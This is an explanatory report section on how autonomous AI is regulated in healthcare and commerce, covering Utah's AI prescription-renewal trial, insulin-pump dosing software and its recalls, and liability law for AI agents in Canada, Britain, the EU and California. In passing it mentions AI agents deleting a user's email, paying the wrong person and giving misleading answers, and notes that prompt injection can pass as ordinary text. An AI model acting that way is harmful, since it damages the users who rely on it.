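### Doctors' objections and the cost of missed pills

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor.

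The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It declined to suspend the trial, because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and noted that several medical professionals had vetted the plan. The board can only advise. The reply addresses the worry about phase 1 well, but the board's argument applies mainly to later phases. The office and the board have since formed a working group.

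The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, made the more detailed case in June, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It asked for independent evidence on whether the AI misses clinically important problems. It also warned of "automation bias", clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If reviewers do this, a high agreement rate could partly reflect their trust in the AI.

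Supporters reply that patients also come to harm when nobody renews their prescriptions. The office cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from "friction", which includes running out of refills and being unable to afford the drug. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its proportional share would be about 1,250 deaths a year, with about 375 due to friction. The AI could prevent only some of those, since it cannot make a drug cheaper. Preventing even a small share of them would be a substantial benefit, but the state acknowledged in its early update on the trial that it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

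Pharmacists in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill of most ongoing medicines without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the last quantity dispensed. The office cites this rule as evidence that prescriptions were already being renewed on limited information. It also weakens the claim that patients need an autonomous AI to avoid running out of medicine, though it helps less if they have no doctor to see when the refill runs out.

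### A wrong renewal against a wrong refusal

Doctronic's default is to renew a prescription at the same dose unless a warning sign appears. A patient's answer that nothing has changed counts in favour of renewal. A missing health record in effect does too, because a patient who declines to share one can still get the drug. The AI cannot lower a dose, so a patient who needs a lower one gets the old dose unless something prompts the AI to involve a doctor.

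Whether this default is sensible depends on the drug. The harms below are possible outcomes, not likely ones.

| Drug | If the AI wrongly renews it | If the patient wrongly goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin, for cholesterol | Muscle damage, especially with certain other drugs | Very little over a week or two |
| Apixaban, to prevent clots | Serious bleeding | A stroke, possibly within days |
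| Metoprolol, for the heart | Fainting from a slow heartbeat | Chest pain or a heart attack after a sudden stop |
| A combined contraceptive pill | A blood clot in somebody who has developed a new risk | An unplanned pregnancy |

Let p be the chance that the drug is no longer right for the patient, W the harm of a wrong renewal and R the harm of a wrong refusal. Renewal does less expected harm when pW < (1 − p)R, or

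p < R / (W + R)

Suppose a wrong renewal of apixaban does 100 units of harm, and a wrong refusal that leaves the patient without it for a week does 25. The AI should renew unless the probability that renewal is wrong exceeds 20%. If a doctor can answer within an hour, referring the case does perhaps one unit of harm to a patient who should have had the drug, and the threshold falls to about 1%. An AI with fast medical support can therefore be much more cautious than one whose patients wait a week for an answer.

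The office's memorandum proposed reversing the default for some of the riskier drugs, so that a missing test would block the renewal, whereas it may go unnoticed under the general design. Before each refill of apixaban, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any worrying answer would bring in a doctor. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at around day 90 and have current laboratory results on file. These rules would have to include a short emergency supply, because a patient who ran out of apixaban while waiting for a blood test could have a stroke.

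The obvious way to have the system approve more requests is to cut the 87 overcautious referrals in every 1,000, and Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to do so. But the office called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" in the data sheet, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes. Loosening the criteria would probably also let through some of the 193 cases that doctors wanted to see. The patient pays the $4 fee before the review, so it gives Doctronic no obvious reason to approve a particular request. But patients who get their pills are more likely to come back, and Pavelle describes repeat use as "off the charts".

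### Who answers for a bad renewal

Suppose the AI renews Omar's spironolactone in phase 3, no doctor sees the prescription, and his potassium rises until he needs emergency treatment. He could try to recover his losses from several parties.

| Party | Why it might have to pay | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | The AI asked too little, or the company should not have relied on his answers without a record | Omar must show that a reasonable provider would have done better, and the standard for an AI is unsettled |
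| The doctor named on the prescription | The renewal went out under that doctor's licence | The doctor may have approved only the general protocol |
| The malpractice insurer | It covers what Doctronic or the doctor owes | The policy has limits, and Doctronic may insure itself instead |
| The pharmacist | Pharmacists must check for dangers they can reasonably detect | The pharmacy's records may also show an active prescription |
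| The state | It approved the trial | Utah law generally protects the state from claims over licences and approvals |

Omar may also bear part of the loss. Utah reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault, and he would recover nothing if his share reached half. Doctronic could argue that he should have mentioned the hospital. He could reply that a patient may not know which of six pills a hospital stopped, and that the company chose a design that depends on his knowing. If the state faced a claim, the contract would require Doctronic to protect the office and the division from the cost.

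The claim against Doctronic is the most promising, but the company had tried to restrict such claims. Under its terms of service, it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office objected that the company was exercising the kind of judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims, and proposed removing the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says in its published answers that companies in the trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Omar therefore has a protection that Ben lacked when his agent's payment went wrong. A public authority reviewed the company's terms, though only after the trial had begun, and can end the trial if the company refuses to change them.

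The office also requires each company to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or to insure itself. Ordinary malpractice insurance covers the acts of clinicians, so an insurer could argue that it doesn't apply because no clinician made the renewal decision. Self-insurance gives patients less security, because a company that pays claims from its own funds may be unable to pay if one software fault injures many people at once.

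### What the FDA has left to Utah

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe it. Every Doctronic renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor who approved either that renewal or the protocol the AI follows. It is unsettled whether approving the protocol meets the federal requirement when the doctor never saw the prescription.

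The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates medical devices, including some software. Federal law exempts certain programs that advise clinicians if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. A system that sends renewals straight to a pharmacy would struggle to meet that condition. Even so, the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Choosing not to enforce the law does not mean the FDA has found the AI safe, and the agency could change its mind. Opponents would find it hard to force the agency to act, because the US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review the FDA's decisions not to enforce.

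*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah approved three more trials in October. One company in the state's programme, Nolla Health, may use its AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, so Utah no longer limits AI to renewing prescriptions that doctors wrote. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, mentions about 40 further proposals and several ways to regulate such systems permanently. Under one of these, an AI would earn a licence much as a doctor does. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would oversee it afterwards.

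## Insulin pumps that set their own doses

Utah's prescription AI can renew a prescription but cannot change the dose. Control-IQ, a program that runs on Tandem Diabetes Care's insulin pumps, can change a dose every five minutes without anyone's approval. The FDA authorised it in December 2019, so automated insulin delivery has a much longer public record of trials, faults and recalls than any AI agent.

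People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or death within hours, while too little lets glucose rise and can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones in the blood. A pump delivers insulin as a slow background flow (basal insulin) and as larger single doses (boluses), mostly for meals.

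### How the pump chooses a dose

A sensor under the skin sends glucose readings to the pump. Control-IQ uses these readings, the insulin it has already delivered, and whatever the user has entered about food, exercise or sleep to predict the glucose level 30 minutes ahead. The diabetes news site diaTribe lists how the system responds to each prediction.

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What Control-IQ does |
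|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops basal insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the rate in the user's settings |
| Above 160 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Also gives a correction bolus, at most once an hour |

According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ Technology*, a reference sheet for users, the program works out the correction that would bring glucose down to 110 and delivers 60% of it. Leaving aside insulin still active from earlier doses, that is

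dose = 0.6 × (G − 110) / F

where G is the glucose level to correct and F is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose. If G is 230 and F is 40, the full correction is 3 units and the pump gives 1.8. The caution makes sense because a pump can add insulin later but cannot take any back. After too large a dose, it can only stop the basal flow and warn the user, who has to eat some sugar.

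On most systems, the user still enters the grams of carbohydrate in each meal and confirms the dose that a calculator suggests. The user also enters a body weight and a typical daily insulin total, and tells the pump about exercise. ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes educators, compares five current systems, of which the iLet automates the most. iLet users say only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller for them, and they cannot give themselves a manual bolus.

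By default, the calculator fills in the latest sensor reading. The FDA's decision memo on Control-IQ, reproduced by the medical-software firm Innolitics, covers 18,928 boluses from a trial, about 90% of which users accepted unchanged. When glucose started above 250, a run of low readings followed 13% of the accepted doses and 9% of those the user had adjusted. This may be because the calculator doesn't account for whether glucose is rising or falling, but users chose when to adjust, so the two groups of doses may have differed in other ways. Tandem responded by changing the user guide and training materials. ADCES still advises against overriding the suggested dose in most cases, because the calculator subtracts insulin that is still active and a person may forget to.

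### What happens when the sensor data stop

Summer Yue's email agent would have done no harm by stopping, but an insulin pump that stops can put its user in hospital. A pump that continues at its last automatic rate may be delivering extra insulin in response to a high glucose reading from an hour earlier. The designers therefore had to choose a fallback that is tolerable without any glucose readings.

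| System | Without sensor data |
|---|---|
| t:slim X2 and Mobi (Control-IQ) | After 20 minutes, basal rates programmed in advance |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, a basal rate from the algorithm that no longer responds to glucose |
| twiist | Programmed basal rates within about half an hour |
| MiniMed 780G | A steady rate from the algorithm; programmed rates if the user does not enter a blood reading in time |
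| iLet | Automated doses based on blood readings the user enters, for up to 72 hours; then no insulin until the sensor reconnects |

The iLet is easier to set up because it needs only the user's weight to start. But this also means it has no programmed rates to return to, so its users need another way to take insulin if the sensor is out for more than three days.

A fallback can also be worse than the fault that triggers it. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) describes a self-check in the Tandem Mobi that could wrongly detect a failure in the motor that makes the pump vibrate. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and cut its connection to the sensor. MedTech Dive reports more than 17,700 affected pumps, and Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025. A pump that cannot vibrate is less safe, but it also has an audible alarm, and stopping delivery deprives the user of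 insulin they need.

Errors can also occur when glucose readings resume after a gap. In February 2025, Tandem found that a new version, Control-IQ+, could misjudge the glucose trend if the reading was above 255 at the start or end of a gap. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), only 63 pumps were affected. Tandem phoned the customers the day after it began the recall and told them to switch the automation off.

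Every fallback also depends on the user noticing it. The same month, the FDA warned that some people had missed phone alerts they thought they had set up correctly. The nursing organisation AONL (2025) reports that some of these cases may have contributed to serious harm, including death.

### What the FDA requires

US law puts any new type of medical device in the highest risk class, class III, unless the FDA decides otherwise. At Tandem's request, the FDA created a class II category for software that calculates doses and commands a separate pump to deliver them, called an "interoperable automated glycemic controller". FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) contains the rules for this category. The right-hand column shows how Tandem met them, according to the decision memo.

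| Subject | What the order requires | What Tandem provided |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Clinical data from the intended users in realistic situations; proof that a tested control covers every hazard | A randomised trial and a hazard analysis |
| Interfaces | Secure pairing, shared information about batteries and errors, and safe operation when data fall outside the specified bounds | Tested communication software and a plan for working with other device makers |
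| Lost communication | Safe treatment when a connection drops and when it returns, with test results | Failsafe features |
| Logging | A record of commands and confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and the responses to them, and lost connections | Time-stamped records that also cover every calculation and key press |
| Human factors | A study showing that intended users can operate the device safely, and a training plan | A simulation with 60 trained participants |
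| After the sale | A written division of duties between manufacturers for complaints, investigations and injury reports | Procedures agreed with the makers of connected devices |

The order requires a controller to record its alarms but does not specify which alarms it must have. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Omnipod 5 algorithm lists alerts for low glucose, a lost sensor signal and maximum insulin delivery. Control-IQ has those alerts and one for high glucose.

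The order contains almost no numerical thresholds either. It repeatedly requires measures that are "appropriate, as determined by FDA". This lets the agency adapt the rules to each product, but outsiders have little to check its decisions against.

The sensor, the controller and the pump may come from three companies, each of which could blame the others for a wrong dose. AI agents have a similar problem, as Shavit and colleagues' plane ticket example shows. To address this, the FDA makes the controller's manufacturer settle in advance who will investigate. The FDA also restricts the controller to sensors and pumps it has cleared for this use, unless it accepts another type.

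Later products have a shorter route to market because a manufacturer can show that its product is equivalent to one already in the class. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod 5, compared its algorithm with Control-IQ. Medtronic obtained clearance for a program in the same class in February 2026, according to Innolitics (2026).

### What the trials found

The trial behind Control-IQ's authorisation randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71, in a two-to-one ratio, to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automated dosing. The results after six months were as follows.

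| | Control-IQ: before | Control-IQ: after | Comparison: before | Comparison: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 61% | 71% | 59% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.58% | 1.58% | 2.84% | 2.25% |
| HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over two to three months | 7.40 | 7.06 | 7.40 | 7.39 |

The ten-point rise in the first row equals 2.4 hours a day. The advantage was larger at night, when people are not eating and cannot easily correct the dose themselves. Control-IQ users had glucose above 180 for 22.5% of the night, compared with 39.1% in the other group.

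The safety results are less clear. Nobody in either group had severe low blood glucose. One person in the Control-IQ group had ketoacidosis after the tube that carries insulin into the body failed. That group also had 13 reportable episodes of high glucose or ketones, against two in a comparison group half its size. But home meters recorded about the same number of raised ketone readings in both groups, so Control-IQ users may just have reported more of them to a clinician.

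Two software faults also halted the trial. One caused excess insulin delivery several times, but no one was injured. The other wrongly suspended insulin for about 45 participants, one of whom developed raised ketones. Tandem corrected both faults during the study. If Tandem had skipped the trial, its first customers would probably have discovered them.

The FDA judged the trial too small to measure rare emergencies. Its 112 Control-IQ users had no severe lows in about 56 combined years of use. By the rule of three that applied to Utah's clean reviews, the true rate could still be as high as 3/56, or about five per 100 users a year. The agency therefore ordered a follow-up study of at least 1,354 people for one year. If that study also found no severe lows, the upper limit could fall to about 0.2 per 100 users a year. The agency also wanted a broader group, because the trial's participants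 were unusually well educated. In 2020 it extended the study to children aged 6 to 13 (Innolitics, *Control-IQ Technology*, 2020).

Studies of later products often have weaker designs. Insulet's main trial followed 240 people for 13 weeks with no comparison group. Time in range rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in everyone else. Some of the increase might come from the attention people get in a trial, although the comparison group in Tandem's study got similar attention and did not improve.

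In May 2025 the FDA cleared Control-IQ+ for use with Lyumjev, a faster-acting insulin. The clearance relied on a 13-week trial of 179 people, who had fewer severe lows and less ketoacidosis than patients in a national registry (FDA, 2025). All the trial participants were experienced Control-IQ users, so they were probably already at lower risk than the registry's patients. The trial is reasonable evidence that Lyumjev is safe with the software, but it provides little evidence of how much the software itself helps.

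The same clearance included an approved plan for some future labelling changes that Tandem can make without a new application if it follows the plan. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety needs a new review. This is one way to address the "scope creep" that Michelle Mello feared in Utah.

### A drained battery and a missing decimal point

On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of an iPhone app that displays pump data and, on some phones, lets the user request a bolus. The dosing algorithm had no fault, but the app could crash, and when the phone restarted it, it crashed again. Each cycle added Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

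FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) lists 85,863 affected devices and 224 reported injuries by 15 April, with no deaths. When Tandem wrote to users on 26 March, it knew of one injury that had required medical intervention, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events and two hospitalisations. The company counted only confirmed high blood sugar and events that needed medical intervention, which probably explains why its total was lower than the FDA's.

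Tandem's first update did not stop the problem for everyone, and the company did not fully correct it until 20 August, more than six months after the faulty release. In the meantime, customers had to do most of the work of protecting themselves from Tandem's mistake. The company told them to install the update, charge the pump before going to sleep and carry backup supplies.

The Omnipod 5 fault was in the Android app's dose-entry box. If a user changed a bolus to ".2" units, the app ignored the decimal point and entered 2. If the user typed ".20", it could enter 20, a hundred times the intended dose. If each unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, 2 units instead of 0.2 could take a reading of 150 down to about 50, which is dangerously low. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* lists 28,919 affected devices, two injuries and no deaths.

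Before delivering a wrong dose, the app displayed it and asked the user to confirm it. Insulet told users in its *Medical Device Correction* (2023) that they could safely continue using the app because it "will always deliver the amount you confirm". That is true, but people who have just typed a number expect to see it and may not look closely. The FDA still put the recall in its most serious class. A warning whenever the entered dose was several times the calculated one would have caught many of these errors without relying on the user to notice a missing decimal point.

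Insulet wrote to users on 30 November 2023 and released a correction a week later. After 20 December the app would not work until the user updated it. This requirement protects people who never read their email, but it could leave someone without a connection unable to use the app. In 2025 Insulet recalled its iPhone app over another decimal fault, a failure to recognise a comma as a decimal separator (AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2016-2025*).

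Injury reports are a poor measure of risk because some users never report an injury or never connect it with the device, and some reported injuries turn out to have another cause. But they reveal faults. Insulet learned of the missing decimal point from its users. US law requires manufacturers to pass reports of serious injuries to the FDA, which publishes details of recalls. No such reporting duty applied when Yue's email was deleted or when the customer lost a place in a gym class. Liability law separately determines whether a manufacturer must also compensate the people it injures.

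### What carries over to AI agents

Several of the FDA's requirements would apply with little change to an agent built on a language model. If a log stored each command separately from the other system's confirmation, people could check whether a clinic had cancelled an appointment instead of relying on the agent's account. Human-factors testing could include planted errors, like the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. Companies could agree before release which of them will investigate a complaint.

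These agents also need fallbacks, which will differ by task. If Ben's agent loses access to his inbox, it could let scheduled electricity payments continue and refuse to pay anyone new. An agent that manages Omar's prescriptions should not let his apixaban run out because a database is offline. The iLet's limitation applies here as well, since a user who has handed over all the bills may no longer have a list of what is due, and then has nothing to fall back on if the agent fails.

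Validation is much harder to transfer to a general health agent. Control-IQ has one goal, keeping glucose in range. It measures only glucose and acts only by adjusting insulin within limits. A trial can therefore test nearly everything it does, and the next readings show whether a dose is working. A general health agent may have to balance a patient's symptoms, costs, privacy and wish to avoid hospital, and no sensor can detect that it cancelled the wrong appointment. The FDA also requires safe operation when data fall outside specified bounds, but an email has no such bounds, and a prompt injection can look like an ordinary sentence.

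A more capable model could infer from a message that the user has a stomach bug and is not eating, which Control-IQ cannot do. One way to use this advantage is to let the agent supply information while a tested controller sets the doses. However, the controller offers only partial protection against a wrong entry. Suppose an agent records a meal as 90 grams of carbohydrate instead of 30, for a user who needs one unit per 10 grams. The calculator suggests 9 units instead of 3. If the user's basal rate is 1 unit an hour, stopping it for two hours offsets only 2 of the 6 extra units. The user should therefore still confirm the meal dose, and the confirmation screen should show the 90 grams as well as the 9 units, because the user knows what was on the plate.

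## When the business or the software maker pays: Canada, Britain, the EU and California

The FDA's rules determine which manufacturer investigates a wrong insulin dose, but not who compensates the patient. That depends on liability law, which several governments have recently applied to AI or rewritten with AI in mind. These laws protect people who deal with a company's agent and people injured by a defective one, but they do much less for someone whose own agent sends money to the wrong person.

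### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling after a death in the family. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A link in the same answer led to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

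In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

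Moffatt still had to prove the five elements of negligent misrepresentation: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it made the statement carelessly, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and Moffatt lost money as a result. Air Canada's strongest argument was that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another, or to know which part is right. The airline also cited its contract terms but never supplied a copy.

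The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The two fares the tribunal listed add up to C$1,640.36, but it calculated the damages from C$1,630.36, so Moffatt probably got C$10 too little.

The decision does not bind other courts. In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The criticism is fair about carelessness. Rivers had no evidence about how the chatbot worked or how Air Canada had tested it, so he inferred a lack of care largely from the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page. A company with good test records could defend itself better. Rivers had a stronger basis for rejecting the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity, because software has no legal personality.

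The same principle can work against a consumer. Air Canada paid because the chatbot was its own. If Moffatt had sent a personal agent to the website and it had booked the wrong dates, the airline could have argued that the agent was Moffatt's responsibility. US banks apply the same reasoning when their terms make customers liable for the AI agents they use.

### What British regulators expect of businesses

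The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes the same view of a business's own agent as the Canadian tribunal. Its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, says businesses are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or £5 million for a retailer with sales of £50 million, and may also have to compensate its customers.

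Under the guidance, businesses should train an agent on the relevant law, check its work regularly and correct it quickly. In one example, an agent that processes refunds sometimes fails to apply the shop's own returns period, which is longer than the legal minimum. Someone with suitable experience should read the agent's exchanges with customers, notice the pattern and change the agent's instructions. A business that bought its agent from a supplier may be unable to make that change itself, so the CMA suggests discussing the guidance with the supplier.

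Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm briefing, explains that suppliers typically provide AI agents "as is" and disclaim responsibility for their accuracy, so the business that buys an agent usually bears the risk of its actions. A dental clinic could therefore owe its patients compensation for an agent's mistakes and recover nothing from the supplier. English courts can strike out unreasonable exclusions in a supplier's standard terms, but the clinic would have to go to court to find out whether its supplier's exclusions are unreasonable.

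In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA also considered agents that work for consumers. It distinguished the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" from the risk that a faithful one makes mistakes. It then described a service whose agent watches a customer's subscriptions, looks for better deals and switches suppliers.

Suppose Priya, who lives in Leeds, signs up and asks for cheaper broadband. The agent finds a deal that costs £8 a month less and switches her. Her old contract had twelve months to run and a £120 exit fee. She saves £96 over those months, but the fee leaves her £24 worse off. The new supplier pays the service a £40 commission. The left-hand column lists the CMA's safeguards, and the right-hand column applies them to Priya's case.

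| Safeguard | What it would mean for Priya |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of limitations, incentives and affiliations | The service tells her which suppliers it searched and that it earns £40 if she switches |
| Mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions | It asks before it cancels her contract, ideally on a screen that shows the exit fee |
| Monitoring of complaints, with human oversight | If other customers complain about exit fees, a member of staff investigates |
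| Audit logs | A record shows whether the agent read the exit fee before it switched her |
| Clear accountability, including liability for acts outside the customer's instructions | The service says in advance who pays if it switches something she told it to leave alone |

The CMA's safeguards are illustrations, not legal duties. The last one does not settle Priya's case, because the agent did what she asked but did it badly. She has a firmer right under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires a business to perform a service with reasonable care and skill and prevents it from excluding that duty in its terms. If the law treats her as having a contract for a service, she would probably recover her £24, because a careful broker would have subtracted the exit fee. Such a contract is clearest when the customer pays for the service. A duty of loyalty would address the hidden commission, but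 not an honest mistake such as failing to subtract the exit fee.

Personal agents such as Meta's Muse then arrived before most of the guidance. On 30 October the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission and the media regulator Ofcom issued a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It explains how existing law applies to personal agents and how the four regulators will work together as more people use them, but it does not create a new liability rule. The DRCF had already rejected "my agent did it" as a defence in March.

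The regulators sounded less patient two weeks later, on 16 November, when the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what it expects of companies launching these agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's complaint that companies' engagement with the regulators "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore adds that the government has no published position on agents that use public services for citizens, where a mistake might mean somebody loses a benefit rather than a refund. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that, at the end of the month, the FCA described good and poor practice for financial firms and called for clear limits on agents.

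Lawyers disagree about how much is missing from English law on AI. Freshfields (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, concluded in July that existing law can generally deal with harm from AI. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, considers it unclear whether the consumer, the developer, the payment company or the merchant is liable when an agent's payment goes wrong. Both views can be right, because even if a judge can always reach an answer from general principles, a customer who has lost £300 still needs to know who is liable without hiring a barrister.

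### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and, like it, imposes strict liability. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An agent already on sale by then stays under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it, which may happen often with such software.

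A directive works through national law, and according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the member states had until 9 December to pass theirs. The EU's highest court held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. So in a country that is late, an injured user has to rely on the older national rules, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can.

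Marta, a hypothetical patient, lives in a country that has adopted the rules. She takes the blood thinner apixaban twice a day, and a paid agent reorders her medicines. The agent treats "90 tablets" as a 90-day supply, but they last her 45 days. On day 44 she asks whether a refill is coming, and the agent answers that none is due yet. She goes four days without the drug and has a stroke.

Her claim would first depend on whether the agent is a product. Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet, and its developer is treated as a manufacturer. The company that made the underlying model may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, Marta can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. The directive does not treat information alone as a product, and the provider might argue that its answer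 on day 44 was only information. The failure to reorder is harder to describe as information.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning after release. If the provider advertised medicine reordering, Marta was entitled to expect the agent to count tablets correctly. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to directly answering Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap, because the company must pay whether or not anybody could have predicted the particular mistake.

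Marta probably cannot see the agent's logs or test results. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It must also presume a defect if she shows that the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

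She also has to prove that the defect caused the stroke, since some people have strokes while taking apixaban correctly. The court presumes causation if the agent was defective and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The provider can rebut each of these presumptions, for example with a scan suggesting that the stroke had another cause. It could also argue that Marta should have noticed the emptying box, though the agent's false reassurance weakens that argument. A court may reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault.

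Suppose the same agent also pays Marta's dentist and sends €3,000 to a stranger with a similar name.

| | Missed reorder | Mistaken transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of loss | Personal injury | Purely financial |
| Claim under the directive | Yes, once she has proved the defect and the cause or a court has presumed them | No |
| What she can recover under it | Treatment, care and lost earnings, and compensation for pain where national law allows | Nothing |
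| Can the provider's terms exclude liability? | Not for a claim under the directive | Sometimes, within the limits of consumer contract law |
| Other routes | Contract or negligence | Contract, payment law, or a claim against the stranger |

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. It covers financial loss only when the loss results from one of these. Marta can claim €3,000 in wages lost because of the stroke, but not the €3,000 that went to the stranger.

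Courts in many countries are cautious about imposing liability for financial loss because it can spread without limit. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about careless auditors, of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". This concern hardly applies to a wrong transfer, which involves one victim and a known sum. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make fault-based AI claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Marta's best ways to recover the €3,000 are therefore her contract and the rules on payments.

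People can also claim when an agent deletes their personal files, but only if the data are not for professional use. According to the preamble, a victim who can restore the data free of charge may have suffered no financial loss. If Summer Yue had lived in the EU, a claim for her email would probably have failed for that reason alone. The exemption for free, open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity would have been another obstacle. A company that builds a paid agent on such software is liable for defects in the agent, including those in the free part.

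Britain has left the EU, so it does not have to follow. Its strict liability law dates from 1987, and lawyers have long disputed whether software alone counts as a product under it. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposes in *Product liability* to include software and AI systems, to compensate people for destroyed data, and to let courts presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. None of its main proposals would cover a mistaken transfer. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

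### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant in a California court therefore could not use Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it.

The law does not create a new right to compensation. The injured person still has to prove negligence, a defective product or a broken contract, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. If Ben, whose agent paid a former flatmate instead of his roofer, sued the agent's provider in California, AB 316 would remove one of the provider's defences. He would still face the "as-is" clause in his contract and the general reluctance of US courts to compensate purely financial losses outside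 contract law.

The excuse would probably have failed anyway, since no court treats software as a person. The statute is most useful against a subtler version. Defendants sometimes argue that an independent act, such as a stranger's crime, broke the causal link between their carelessness and the harm. AB 316 stops a company from presenting its agent's decision as such an act.

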